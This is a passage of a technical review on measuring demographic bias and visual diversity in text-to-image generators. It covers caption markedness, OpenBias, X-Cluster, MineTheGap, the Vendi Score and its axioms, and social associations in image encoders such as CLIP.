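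The default depends on who is describing the image. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite a study in which English-speaking describers called a woman "Asian", while Chinese describers called her "middle-aged". In another, Japanese describers often used "foreign" for pictures from MS-COCO, most of which came from Europe and the United States.

An omitted race word is therefore not evidence that a group is absent. Suppose a model describes 100 pictures, 80 of a white person and 20 of a Black person, and mentions race for one of the white people and 12 of the Black people. "Black" then makes up 12 of the 13 race words, or 92 per cent, but appears in only 12 per cent of the descriptions. The true share of Black people is 20 per cent, which can't be calculated from the word counts.

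Comparing how often the same word appears for two prompts is safer, but it works only if the model is equally likely to mention a person's race for both, which isn't guaranteed. Van Miltenburg and colleagues found that describers often mentioned ethnicity when people wore traditional clothes, and suggest that describers may also do so when a picture contains little else to describe. A model that learned from such descriptions might mention race more often for a Black CEO against a plain background than for a Black nurse in a busy ward.

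The same problem can affect embeddings. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested whether CLIP placed pictures of white people closer to "a photo of a person" than to "a photo of a white person". This happened for 51, 54 and 33 per cent of the pictures in three datasets. These figures are weak evidence for the study's claim of a preference for the unspecified phrase in all three, since two are close to half and the third is a minority. The better evidence for a white default is that the rate was much lower for other groups in two of the datasets.

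*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) studies whom Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 depict when a prompt gives no demographic guidance, but it relies on estimates of gender, race and skin tone. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) examines an earlier step, the rewriting of prompts before generation. It measures how much more detail the rewriting adds when a prompt names a cultural context than when it names no country.

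Luccioni and colleagues also use "markedness" for visual distinctiveness. Captions rarely named the profession in the prompt, but 81 per cent of those for police officers did, and BLIP named the profession for 70 per cent of the doctors and 46 per cent of the firefighters. The researchers suggest that distinctive uniforms partly explain these higher rates. The other professions were harder to recognise or less worth mentioning, though no less present in the pictures.

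### Categories that a language model proposes

One way to deal with omissions is to ask the same question about every image, but then somebody has to choose the questions. D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues (2024), in *OpenBias*, give this job to a language model. *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the steps:

1. The language model reads a set of captions, which will serve as prompts. For each one it proposes possible biases, such as gender, with a list of classes and a question that would tell them apart.
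2. The generator produces several images from each caption.
3. A question-answering model assigns each image to one of the classes, and the program measures how unevenly the images are distributed.

D'Incà and colleagues applied this method to Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2 and XL, and report that the results agreed with human judgement and with methods that use fixed categories. The method doesn't need hand-picked categories, but it still labels every image. It also sets the categories before analysing any images, so it can miss a bias that the caption doesn't suggest.

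*AutoDebias* (2025) reports an accuracy of 31.1 per cent for OpenBias and 91.6 per cent for its own competing method. The comparison is not entirely fair, because it included detailed traits that OpenBias was not designed to detect, such as spiky hair and sleeve tattoos, and because OpenBias evaluates whole sets of images.

*Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) presents X-Cluster, a program that derives criteria for grouping images from the images themselves. One model captions every image, and a language model uses all the captions to propose criteria, such as hair colour or mood. For each criterion, the captioning model describes every image again, covering only that criterion. The language model then turns these descriptions into named clusters and assigns each image to one.

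Asking about each criterion separately reduces the problem of omissions. When Liu and colleagues deliberately gave X-Cluster a meaningless criterion, "action" for pictures of fruit, it put 98.3 per cent of the images in a cluster called "Not visible". A free caption would not have mentioned any action.

They tested two generators from 2023, DALL-E 3 and SDXL, with 100 images for each of nine occupations, or 1,800 images in total. X-Cluster found ten criteria, including gender, race, hair colour, attire and accessories. For each occupation and criterion, they calculated a bias score from the normalised entropy, following OpenBias:

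$$\text{bias} = 1 + \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln p_i}{\ln K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clusters and $p_i$ is the share of images in cluster $i$. The formula printed in the paper omits the first $p_i$, but without it the score would not stay between 0 and 1, the range the paper gives. A score of 0 means the images are spread evenly across the clusters, and 1 means they all fall into one.

The score is not proportional to the imbalance. With two clusters, a 70/30 split scores only 0.12 and a 90/10 split scores 0.53. The score also depends on how many clusters the language model names. If it named two more clusters that contained no images of that occupation, the 90/10 split would score 0.77 for the same images.

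DALL-E 3 was less biased than SDXL on gender, race, age and skin tone, but both showed moderate to strong biases on criteria that audits seldom cover, such as hair colour and attire. SDXL mostly gave CEOs grey hair, while DALL-E 3 gave them dark hair. Liu and colleagues speculate that OpenAI's safeguards corrected only the well-known biases. Discovering criteria exposed biases that an audit limited to gender and race would have missed. But not all of these criteria matter equally, and the program can't determine whether showing too few blond CEOs is a social problem.

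Liu and colleagues also asked 54 people to rate the images. The program's scores differed from theirs by 0.14 on average, and the two agreed on the most common cluster 72.3 per cent of the time. Most disagreements were about age, skin tone and accessories. The participants received the ten criteria in advance, so the comparison tests the scoring but not whether X-Cluster found the right criteria.

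The describing model's bias can affect the clusters, as a test with photographs shows. Liu and colleagues took 80 photographs of people in four occupations, with equal numbers of men and women in each, and had X-Cluster group them by occupation. With general captions, the shares of men and women in the resulting clusters differed by 19.4 percentage points on average. Captions that described only the occupation reduced this to 4.9 points. Something in the general captions had evidently led the program to assign different occupations to men and women.

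X-Cluster derives its categories from a set of images, but it still assigns them to individual images. On a dataset of 162,770 celebrity photographs, its gender clusters matched the existing labels 99.1 per cent of the time, so for gender it is an accurate classifier. DALL-Eval fixed its categories in advance and OpenBias takes them from the prompts, but all three methods label each generated person whenever the category is demographic.

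### Word frequencies in 103 generators

Pooling the words from all the captions avoids sorting the images. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) develops a measure of this type and describes it as working "without any preconceived notions". *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) applies it to 103 generators released between August 2022 and December 2024. The researchers prompted each generator with the names of 100 random objects, made three images per object, and captioned the images with BLIP.

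The measure, called distribution bias, counts the things that appear in the captions but not in the prompts. The program sorts the words from most to least frequent and rescales their counts so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0. It then calculates the area under the resulting curve:

$$B_D = \sum_{i=1}^{M-1} \frac{\tilde n_i + \tilde n_{i+1}}{2}, \qquad \tilde n_i = \frac{n_i - n_{\min}}{n_{\max} - n_{\min}}$$

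Here $n_i$ is the count of word $i$ and $M$ is the number of different words. Despite the name, a lower value means more bias. If five words appear 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 times, $B_D$ is 2. If they appear 10, 3, 3, 2 and 2 times, one word dominates and $B_D$ falls to 0.75.

The measure gives no score for the most even distribution, in which all the words are equally common, because the formula would divide zero by zero. Like an effective number, the score also does not depend on which word is more common, so swapping the counts for "man" and "woman" would leave it unchanged.

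Different types of generator score about the same on this measure. General-purpose generators averaged 10.8, those adapted for photographic realism 11.1, for animation 10.4 and for other art 10.0, with a standard deviation of 3 to 4 within each group. Vice and colleagues' conclusion that art and animation generators are more biased comes mainly from two other measures: how far the objects in the picture differ from those in the prompt, and how often a classifier fails to recognise the requested object. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 14.0, better than version 1.4 at 11.7, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large scored 11.6, slightly worse than version 1.4. These scores only partly support their claim that distribution bias improved with each major version of Stable Diffusion.

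The prompts named objects, so none of this is direct evidence about how the generators depict people. The method would also need changes before it could be applied to people. Vice and colleagues delete common colour words, including "black", "white" and "brown", because these distorted the counts for objects. The same step would delete many of the words that refer to race in descriptions of people.

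### Searching for missing variations

A different approach is to write down what a prompt leaves open and check whether the images cover it. Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues (2025), in *MineTheGap*, do this automatically, and also search for the prompts with the largest gaps:

1. A language model writes 15 short prompts.
2. For each prompt, the generator produces 15 images, and the language model writes 15 variations that fill in details. For "a doctor", one might be "a female doctor".
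3. The program uses CLIP to compare every image with every variation, and calculates a bias score for the prompt.
4. It keeps the five most biased prompts, has the language model write two altered versions of each, adds five new random prompts, and repeats the process.

The score has two parts. For each variation, the program finds the most similar image, which gives 15 similarities, and takes the fourth lowest. A low value means several variations have no matching image. The program then does the reverse, finding the most similar variation for each image, to detect images that fit none of the variations. It averages the two values and divides the result by the mean similarity of all pairs. Lower scores mean more bias.

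Suppose there are only two variations, "a male nurse" and "a female nurse", and the program takes the lowest value instead of the fourth lowest. Each of two images has a similarity of 0.30 with the variation it fits and 0.22 with the other. If both images show women, the two parts are 0.22 and 0.30, the mean similarity is 0.26, and the score is 1.00. If one image shows a man and the other a woman, both parts are 0.30 and the score rises to 1.15.

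The method never assigns an image to a category, although the variations can name categories. An auditor can also use it to see which variations lack a matching image. But because the method uses the fourth lowest value, a generator can miss three variations without a penalty. If only three of the 15 variations mentioned Black people, the generator could miss all three.

To validate the score, Cohen and colleagues used the *Stable Bias* pictures of professions from Stable Diffusion 1.4, with variations that combined gender and race. They compared the ranking of professions by bias with the size of the largest demographic group in each profession's real workforce. The rank correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the method in *Stable Bias* and 0.64 for OpenBias. Replacing the CLIP encoder with SigLIP or SigLIP 2 lowered the correlation to 0.63 and 0.62 respectively, below both other methods.

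A separate survey of 40 pairs of prompts supports the search itself. For each pair, participants saw one set of images from a prompt the search had found and one from a random prompt, and chose the set they thought was less biased. Most chose the random prompt's images in all but a few pairs.

Most of the gaps concerned settings. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell always drew a playing dog on grass. When Cohen and colleagues limited the variations to gender, race and age, the search also found a prompt for which that generator drew only male scientists. They point out that OpenBias can generate the wrong questions. For a caption about a person holding a hot dog, it generated questions about the person's gender and age, but the images didn't show a person.

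MineTheGap has a similar weakness, since it can detect that a variation is missing only if the language model generated that variation. Markedness could also cause errors. If CLIP matches white faces poorly with the word "white", "a white nurse" might count as missing from a set full of white nurses.

Cohen and colleagues found the least bias in Stable Diffusion 1.4, followed by versions 2.1 and 3, and the most in FLUX.1 Schnell, the newest of the four. Vice and colleagues concluded nearly the opposite, that general-purpose generators were becoming less biased. The difference probably comes from what they measured. Generators do better on Vice and colleagues' overall score when they draw what the prompt names and add little else, while the score in Cohen and colleagues' MineTheGap favours variety in whatever the prompt leaves open. These aims can conflict, since raising the guidance scale,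 which strengthens the prompt's influence, increased bias on Cohen and colleagues' score in all three versions of Stable Diffusion.

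## Scoring a set of images by how dissimilar they are

The methods so far compare a set of images with something else, such as identity prompts, another group's images or a list of variations. An auditor can also compare the images in a set only with one another and combine their similarities into one number. This measures visible variety without requiring the auditor to specify any groups.

### Average dissimilarity

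The simplest score is average dissimilarity, which is 1 minus the similarity of two images, averaged over all pairs. Friedman and Dieng point out that it becomes less sensitive as the number of types grows. If the types are equally common and wholly distinct, and each image is also paired with itself, the average is 0.5 for two types, 0.75 for four, 0.875 for eight and 0.94 for sixteen. Going from two types to four therefore adds 0.25, but going from eight to sixteen adds only 0.06. Dividing 1 by the average similarity fixes this, because the result equals the number of types in each case.

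A more serious weakness is that the average ignores whether features vary together. Suppose two images have a similarity of 1 if the people in them match in both gender and age group, 0.5 if they match in one, and 0 if they match in neither. One generator draws only young women and older men, in equal numbers. Another draws young women, older women, young men and older men equally often. Average dissimilarity is 0.5 for both, although the first generator never draws an older woman. Mitchell and colleagues raised the same problem about sets that contain Black men and white women but no Black women.

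The average distance also tends to be higher when images cluster at the extremes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, place 16 points in a square. With four points in each corner, the average distance is 0.91, the highest possible, while a more even spread over the square gives 0.71. An auditor who relied on this average could prefer a generator that drew only very light and very dark skin to one that also covered the range in between.

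### How the Vendi Score works

Friedman and Dieng designed the Vendi Score to avoid the first two problems. For a set of $n$ images, the calculation has four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every pair of images and arrange the results in a table $K$ with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Each image has a similarity of 1 with itself.
2. Divide every entry by $n$.
3. Find the eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ of the result.
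4. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues and take its exponential:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \ln \lambda_i\right)$$

The third step is the least intuitive, but if the similarity function is the cosine, we can picture each embedding as an arrow of length 1. The program finds the direction along which the squares of the arrows' components have the largest sum, then repeats the search among directions at right angles to those already found. Each eigenvalue is one direction's share of the total across all directions. These shares add up to 1, so they can replace the shares of types in the entropy formula. If all the arrows coincide, one direction has the whole total and the score is 1. If all $n$ arrows are at right angles to one another, each of $n$ directions has a share of $1/n$ and the score is $n$.

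The similarity function must be positive semidefinite, as cosine similarity is, so that no eigenvalue is negative. In the example with gender and age, the generator that draws only young women and older men has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and a score of 2. The other generator has eigenvalues of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 and a score of 2.83, so the Vendi Score is lower for the generator with missing combinations.

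Friedman and Dieng prove four properties:

- **Effective number.** The score is $n$ if all the images are wholly dissimilar and 1 if they are all identical.
- **Identical elements.** Merging identical images into one and adding up their weights leaves the score unchanged, so an auditor can calculate with types instead of images.
- **Symmetry.** The order of the images makes no difference.
- **Partitioning.** If a set consists of groups with a similarity of 0 between them, its score depends only on the groups' sizes and their own scores.

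For groups with shares $p_i$ and scores $\text{VS}_i$, the partitioning formula is

$$\text{VS} = e^{H(p)} \prod_i \text{VS}_i^{\,p_i}$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the shares. This has an awkward consequence for audits. Suppose half of the images show the same man and the other half show women with a score of 10 among themselves. If men and women were wholly dissimilar, the whole set would score $2 \times \sqrt{1 \times 10}$, or 6.3. Replacing the men with more women of the same variety would raise the score to 10. A set without men can thus score higher than one with equal numbers of men and women. The first set would also get the same 6.3 if men and women each had a score of 3.16, so the score doesn't reveal that only the men look alike.

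Similarity scores are better than labels at detecting a lack of variety within categories. Friedman and Dieng found that some generative adversarial networks, an older kind of image generator, produced images in every category of a labelled dataset, but those images had a lower Vendi Score than the dataset itself.

### Uneven shares and similar types

A low score can mean that one type dominates or that the types look alike to the encoder. Take two types with equal shares and a similarity of 0.8 between them. After the division by $n$, the table for the two types is

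$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, so its score is about 1.38. A set of two wholly dissimilar types with shares of 90 and 10 per cent has the same eigenvalues, so an auditor can't tell from the score which of the two sets produced it.

More generally, if the types have shares $p$ and $1-p$ and a similarity of $s$, the eigenvalues are

$$\frac{1 \pm \sqrt{1 - 4p(1-p)(1-s^2)}}{2}$$

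The score therefore depends only on the product of $p(1-p)$, which measures how even the shares are, and $1-s^2$, which measures how different the types are.

| Shares of the two types | Score if wholly dissimilar | Score if similarity is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 70 and 30 | 1.84 | 1.33 |
| 90 and 10 | 1.38 | 1.16 |
| 100 and 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With a similarity of 0.8, the score falls by only 0.05 between an even split and a 70/30 split. Variation in lighting or pose could easily hide such a small change.

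The similarities between pairs of images distinguish the two sets. In the even set, half of all pairs have a similarity of 1 and half have 0.8, while in the 90/10 set 82 per cent have 1 and 18 per cent have 0. The average dissimilarity is 0.10 in the even set and 0.18 in the 90/10 set. With real images, variation within each type blurs these patterns, but reporting the average dissimilarity and a histogram of the similarities alongside the Vendi Score still gives readers a better chance of telling the two cases apart.

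An older measure from ecology distinguishes these two sets. In 2012, Leinster and Cobbold's *Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity* extended the Hill numbers to account for similarity between species. Their measure starts from the average similarity of each item to the whole set. In the version based on Shannon entropy, the even set scores 1.11 and the 90/10 set scores 1.38. But the measure can still give very different sets the same score, since a set of two wholly dissimilar types split about 98 to 2 also scores 1.11. Friedman and Dieng object that the measure doesn't account for correlations between features. In the example with gender and age, it gives both generators a score of 2.

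### Giving rare types more weight

*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* extends the score to a family with an order $q$, in the same way as the Hill numbers:

$$\text{VS}_q = \left(\sum_{i} \lambda_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

The sum covers the eigenvalues above zero. As the order $q$ approaches 1, the formula approaches the original Vendi Score. Orders below 1 give more weight to rare types, and orders above 1 give more to common types. At infinite order, the score is 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue. In one of the paper's examples, a set contained four classes of coloured shapes, one of them very rare. The original score was about 3, and lower orders gave scores closer to 4.

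A low order seems useful for an audit because an under-represented group is a rare type, but a low order can also count noise as diversity. The table compares the 90/10 split with a set of 100 nearly identical images in which every pair has a similarity of 0.99.

| Order $q$ | Two wholly dissimilar types, 90 and 10 | 100 nearly identical images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.90 | 61 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 3.9 |
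| 1 | 1.38 | 1.11 |
| Infinite | 1.11 | 1.01 |

At order 0.1, the nearly identical images score as high as 61 completely distinct types. The slight differences between the images produce 99 tiny eigenvalues, and a low order gives these almost as much weight as the single large one. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* recommends orders from 0.1 to 0.5 for measuring the diversity of generative models. Those orders work for clearly separated types such as coloured shapes, but with photographs an auditor should first check how a set of near-copies scores. The paper recommends infinite order for finding duplicates, which would suit an auditor who suspects a generator keeps drawing the same face.

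No choice of $q$ helps to distinguish imbalance from similarity. The two sets with a score of 1.38 have the same eigenvalues, so they have the same score for every $q$.

### Faces and backgrounds

Friedman and Dieng let the user choose any suitable similarity function, and this choice decides what counts as variety. Suppose half of the similarity comes from the face and half from the background. If four images show the same man in four wholly different rooms, every pair has a similarity of 0.5. One eigenvalue is then 0.625 and the other three are 0.125, which gives a score of about 2.93. Four different people in the same room get the same score, because every pair again has a similarity of 0.5.

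The two sets get different scores if the face is given more weight. With a weight of 0.9 on the face, the man in four rooms scores 1.42 and the four people in one room score 3.94. An encoder for whole images has no such setting. Its training determines how much weight faces and backgrounds get, and the auditor usually doesn't know those weights.

*GeoDiv* (2026), a study of geographical diversity, gives some evidence about this weight. It measures several kinds of variety separately, using the entropy of a model's answers to questions about each image. The Vendi Score correlated moderately with variety in the main object, but only weakly with variety in the background, in apparent affluence and in how well maintained things looked. *GeoDiv* concludes that the Vendi Score mostly reflects the main object. This suggests that background details such as wallpaper have little effect on the score,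 but it also means that the score could miss a generator that sets every picture from one country in a poor neighbourhood.

Categories can also enter through the similarity function. *CuRe* (2025), which evaluates how generators depict cultural artefacts, calculates a Vendi Score from attributes such as country and continent. It assigns each generated picture to the artefact whose reference image is closest. *CuRe* acknowledges that the quality of the score depends entirely on this assignment and on the choice of similarity function, both of which depend on the encoder. If an auditor did the same with people and ethnicities, the method would be label-based, even though the final formula contains no categories.

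Cropping the images to the faces removes most of the background's effect on the score, but it requires software that finds every face, and the score still depends on the choice of face encoder. Developers train face recognition encoders to give different people dissimilar embeddings, even when those people belong to the same demographic group.

Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues (2024) used such an encoder in *VariFace* and reported an average cosine similarity of 0.0032 over 10,000 generated faces. If every pair in a set of 100 faces were that dissimilar, the Vendi Score would be almost 100, its maximum. Face embeddings contain some information about race and gender, and they form clusters by group in Yeung and colleagues' plots. But those clusters can have little effect on a score this close to its maximum.

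### Which axioms the score meets

Mironov and Prokhorenkova test 14 diversity measures against three axioms for sets of a fixed size:

- **Monotonicity.** Making some of the items less similar, without making any pair more similar, must increase the score.
- **Uniqueness.** Replacing a duplicate with an item that is new to the set must increase the score.
- **Continuity.** Tiny changes in similarity must not make the score jump.

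None of the 14 measures satisfies all three properties. The Vendi Score satisfies only continuity. Average dissimilarity fails only uniqueness, as does Leinster and Cobbold's measure.

Their counterexample to monotonicity places three items on a circle and uses the cosine of the angle between two items as their similarity. The second item is 0.6 radians from the first, and the third is another 1.4 radians along. Moving the third item 0.1 radians further from both lowers the Vendi Score from 1.941 to 1.916. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* lists monotonicity among its axioms for diversity and claims that its scores satisfy the same axioms as the Hill numbers. The counterexample shows that this claim is wrong for the original Vendi Score. Friedman and Dieng don't list monotonicity among the properties they prove.

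Some of the cosines in this example are negative, which is rare with whole-image embeddings, but the failure can also occur without negative cosines. Suppose image C has a similarity of 0.6 with image A and 0.7 with image B. Lowering the similarity of A and B from 0.1 to 0 reduces the Vendi Score from 2.16 to 2.11. As A and B move apart, C's embedding gets closer to a weighted sum of theirs, so it adds less that is distinct from them.

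More surprisingly, the score also fails uniqueness. If three items lie on a circle with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3 radians, replacing the middle one with a copy of the first raises the score from 1.19 to 1.23. A generator that repeated a face could therefore score slightly higher than one that drew a third person who looked like a mixture of the other two.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova construct two measures that meet all three axioms. One finds the subset of each size with the largest product of pairwise distances, then adds up these products. A subset that contains a duplicate has a product of zero, so copies add nothing. Finding the best subsets quickly becomes impractical as the set grows. Mironov and Prokhorenkova suggest that such measures might still be usable for around 100 items, but they didn't test this.

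An audit of people probably shouldn't insist on uniqueness. Mironov and Prokhorenkova, who use "diversity" and "coverage" interchangeably, prove that a score satisfying uniqueness and continuity can't depend on which items have duplicates. A set with 97 copies of one face and one copy each of three others would have to score the same as a set with 25 copies of each face. That makes sense for someone searching for new molecules, but an auditor of a generator wants to know that one face appears 97 times. Failing monotonicity is a more serious defect here, because a higher score then doesn't always mean less similar images. The changes in the examples are small, so this defect matters most when two generators have nearly the same score.

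### Sample size and prompts

The Vendi Score of a set can't exceed the number of images in it, so small samples give low scores. If a generator produces four wholly distinct types of image equally often, its true score is 4, but a sample of four images will score about 2.6 on average because some types will usually be missing. With cosine similarity, the score also can't exceed the number of entries in an embedding.

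Friedman and Dieng cite a result that the error in estimating the entropy from $n$ samples shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. In practice, the score can keep rising over a wide range of sample sizes. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (2026) computed it on increasingly large samples from several image datasets, including one of bedrooms and one of 15,803 animal pictures, and found an upward trend in all of them.

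A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose every pair of images has a similarity of 0.61, the average CLIP cosine for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo in Mucher and colleagues' audit. A hundred such images score 11.5, and two hundred score 15.2. The score rises even though the added images differ from the others by the same amount as before.

Auditors should therefore compare only sets of the same size. This matters especially when they compare the variety within groups, which can differ greatly in size. For example, a Vendi Score for the 172 Imagen 4 Fast images classified as Black in Mucher and colleagues' audit would be lower than one for a much larger group partly because there are fewer images. Drawing several random samples of 172 from the larger group would make the comparison fairer.

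Pooling images from different prompts can also inflate the score. If a generator drew the same CEO, the same nurse, the same chef and the same pilot every time, the images for each prompt would score 1, but the pooled images could score up to 4 simply because the auditor asked for four different things. Scoring each prompt separately and then averaging the results is safer.

*Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) proposes a version of the score that accounts for the prompts. *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (2025) calculates Vendi Scores from two kinds of embedding, one of the image alone and one that combines the image with a text, and compares the results with human judgements. An auditor could use the text to focus the embedding on the person, much as Luccioni and colleagues did with their question to BLIP.

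### Many individuals, but how many groups?

Developers can also train a generator to make its images more dissimilar. Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this with a method called DISCO. They wanted to stop generators from repeating the same face when a prompt asks for a group of people. DISCO locates the faces in each picture and computes their embeddings with ArcFace, a face-recognition encoder. It then trains the generator by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward has four parts:

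- how dissimilar the two most similar faces within an image are;
- whether removing the image would make the faces in the remaining images for that prompt more alike on average;
- whether the image shows the requested number of people;
- how well the image scores on a model of human preferences.

Borse and colleagues tested the results on 1,200 prompts for scenes with two to seven people. They counted two faces as the same person if their cosine similarity was at least 0.5. Training raised the share of images without a repeated face from 48.2 to 98.6 per cent for the generator FLUX-Dev. They also grouped all the faces in the test images into distinct identities and divided the number of identities by the number of people requested. This ratio rose from 50.5 to 98.3 per cent.

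The second part of the reward was necessary because a generator can avoid repetition within each picture and still reuse the same few people across pictures. When Borse and colleagues tested the generator Krea-Dev with a reward only for dissimilarity within images, the share of images without repeated faces rose from 45.8 to 78.6 per cent, but the ratio of identities to people requested hardly changed, from 50.6 to 50.8 per cent.

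These measures count individuals, not demographic groups. A quarter of the test prompts specified a single ethnicity for everyone in the scene, such as five people in a café with "Indian ethnicity". With DISCO, 97.7 per cent of the images for these prompts had no repeated face. If the generator followed the prompts, nearly all of these images got a perfect score while showing people of only one ethnicity. Borse and colleagues don't count which ethnicities appear when the prompt doesn't specify any, and they leave demographic balance to future work. DISCO may also have made the people more demographically varied, but its scores don't measure that.

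By contrast, the method in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* rewards named categories. CLIP scores each image for perceived race and gender, and the reward for a set of images is the sum of each category's highest score. An image earns credit only if it is the set's best example of some category, so a tenth distinct white man adds little. A fairness score, which is 1 when all categories are equally common, rose by 0.22 to 0.36 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and by 0.07 to 0.19 for FLUX.1-dev. The fairness score is direct evidence about groups, but it depends on automatic estimates of race and gender.

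Yeung and colleagues combined the two approaches to create faces for training face-recognition software. They labelled photographs by race and gender and trained a generator on the labels so they could generate equal numbers of faces from each group. During generation, they also adjusted the images to increase the Vendi Score of the face embeddings, which made the people within each group more varied.

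Without the race and gender labels, the resulting software's average accuracy on five standard tests was almost unchanged. On a test divided by race, accuracy fell from 87.3 to 83.7 per cent for Asian faces and rose from 93.0 to 93.6 per cent for white ones. Accuracy is only an indirect sign of who was in the training images, but the results suggest that the Vendi Score was no substitute for the labels.

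Yeung and colleagues also found that pushing harder to raise the score lowered image quality. At the strongest setting they tried, the share of high-quality images fell from 62 to 44 per cent. Distorted faces are dissimilar too, which is one reason Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi Score together with a measure of quality.

The best test of these scores would compare them with labelled demographic counts on the same images. A brief search found no study that does this with the Vendi Score. The closest evidence is Mucher and colleagues' audit, which reports average similarity and racial shares, but it covers only three generators, too few to establish how closely the two kinds of measure agree.

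An auditor could first test, without labelling anyone, whether the Vendi Score detects gender imbalance. The auditor would generate images of men and women from identity prompts, mix them in known proportions such as 50/50 and 90/10, and calculate the score for many mixtures of the same size. If the scores for the two proportions largely overlapped, the Vendi Score could not detect even a severe gender imbalance with the encoder used.

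## Whose similarity: encoders and human judges

Regions, association scores, homogeneity gaps and the Vendi Score all depend on judgements of how alike images are. Auditors usually take those judgements from an encoder trained for another purpose.

### What different encoders separate

Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP*, describe how CLIP learns from captions. The program takes a batch of pictures with their captions and compares every caption with every picture. For caption $t_j$ and picture $v_k$, it calculates

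$$s(t_j, v_k) = \frac{\exp(\langle f(t_j), g(v_k)\rangle / \tau)}{\sum_{v}\exp(\langle f(t_j), g(v)\rangle / \tau)}$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the text and image encoders, the angle brackets stand for similarity, and $\tau$ is a learned number that controls how much high similarities stand out. The sum covers all the pictures in the batch. Training raises $s$ for each caption's own picture, which lowers it for the others, and then does the same in the other direction, from pictures to captions.

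CLIP learns to separate two pictures if their captions tend to differ. If captions seldom mention a feature, training does less to make CLIP represent it, which is one way that markedness could enter its embeddings.

Face-recognition encoders learn to separate individuals, while attribute encoders learn to predict labels. The FairFace encoder predicts gender, age and ethnicity, and one trained on the CelebA dataset predicts 40 yes-or-no attributes such as "pale skin" and "young". An auditor who uses embeddings from an attribute encoder may never label an image, but the similarity between those embeddings still depends on the demographic labels used to train the encoder.

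Whether an encoder should register gender depends on its purpose. Zhang and colleagues plotted CLIP embeddings of people in various occupations and found that pictures of the same occupation often lay far apart if the people differed in gender, age or skin tone. They treat this as bias because they think a fair model should place people with the same occupation close together. That makes sense for a search engine, which should find dancers of any gender, but not for an audit of diversity. An encoder that ignored gender would give ten male dancers the same diversity score as five men and five women. Auditors should therefore be careful with encoders that developers have "debiased" in this way.

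### Social associations in encoders

An auditor needs an encoder that represents gender but doesn't confuse it with other things, such as offices. If an encoder places office scenes slightly closer to pictures of men, a generator's CEOs could score as closer to "man" in an association test even if the generator draws male and female CEOs equally often.

Encoders can acquire such associations without any labels. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested two encoders from that year, iGPT and SimCLRv2. Both had learned from ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs without their labels. iGPT learned by predicting the next pixel, and SimCLRv2 learned to recognise altered versions of the same picture, such as cropped or blurred ones.

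Steed and Caliskan adapted 15 tests of human associations by replacing words with pictures. The test for gender and careers used 40 pictures of men, 40 of women, and 21 each for career and family. They chose only family pictures with equal numbers of men and women, so that the gender of the people shown wouldn't create the association. Both encoders they tested, iGPT and SimCLRv2, associated men with careers, with effect sizes of 0.62 and 0.74 respectively.

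At least one encoder showed a significant human-like bias in eight of the 15 tests. Steed and Caliskan used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1, but all eight would also pass at 0.05. The remaining seven tests mostly used fewer than ten pictures per group, so they are weak evidence that no bias exists. The two encoders also disagreed on some tests, although they had learned from the same photographs. iGPT strongly associated lighter skin with pleasant pictures (1.26), while SimCLRv2 showed a slight association in the opposite direction (−0.19).

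Some of these associations may come from the test pictures. If the men in them wore suits more often than the women, even an encoder that only recognised suits would place the men closer to business scenes. Steed and Caliskan acknowledge that a positive result strictly applies only to the pictures they used.

More recent evidence links CLIP's associations to its training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues studied versions of CLIP trained on that dataset. For each of 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they found the pictures that had the word in their captions and showed only men or only women. They calculated the share showing women, then checked whether CLIP placed the word closer to pictures of women or of men.

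The share of women explained 57 to 71 per cent of the variation in CLIP's associations, depending on which photographs of men and women the researchers used for the comparison. The fit was best with photographs from LAION-400M itself. These percentages describe differences between words, so they leave out any bias towards men that all the words share. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with pictures of people who weren't white. The researchers had to run a labelling program on about 200 million detected people to trace the gender associations in an encoder that label-free methods rely on.

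CLIP's text and image encoders can also have different biases. Zhang and colleagues found a significant association between men and careers in the image embeddings. They didn't find it in the text embeddings, where they instead found a strong association between men and the liberal arts rather than science, the reverse of the stereotype. Comparing pictures with pictures may therefore give different results from comparing pictures with phrases. *From Global to Local* (2025) found that the social bias in CLIP depends on the data used to measure it, so an auditor can't use a single bias score to predict how an encoder will behave on generated portraits.

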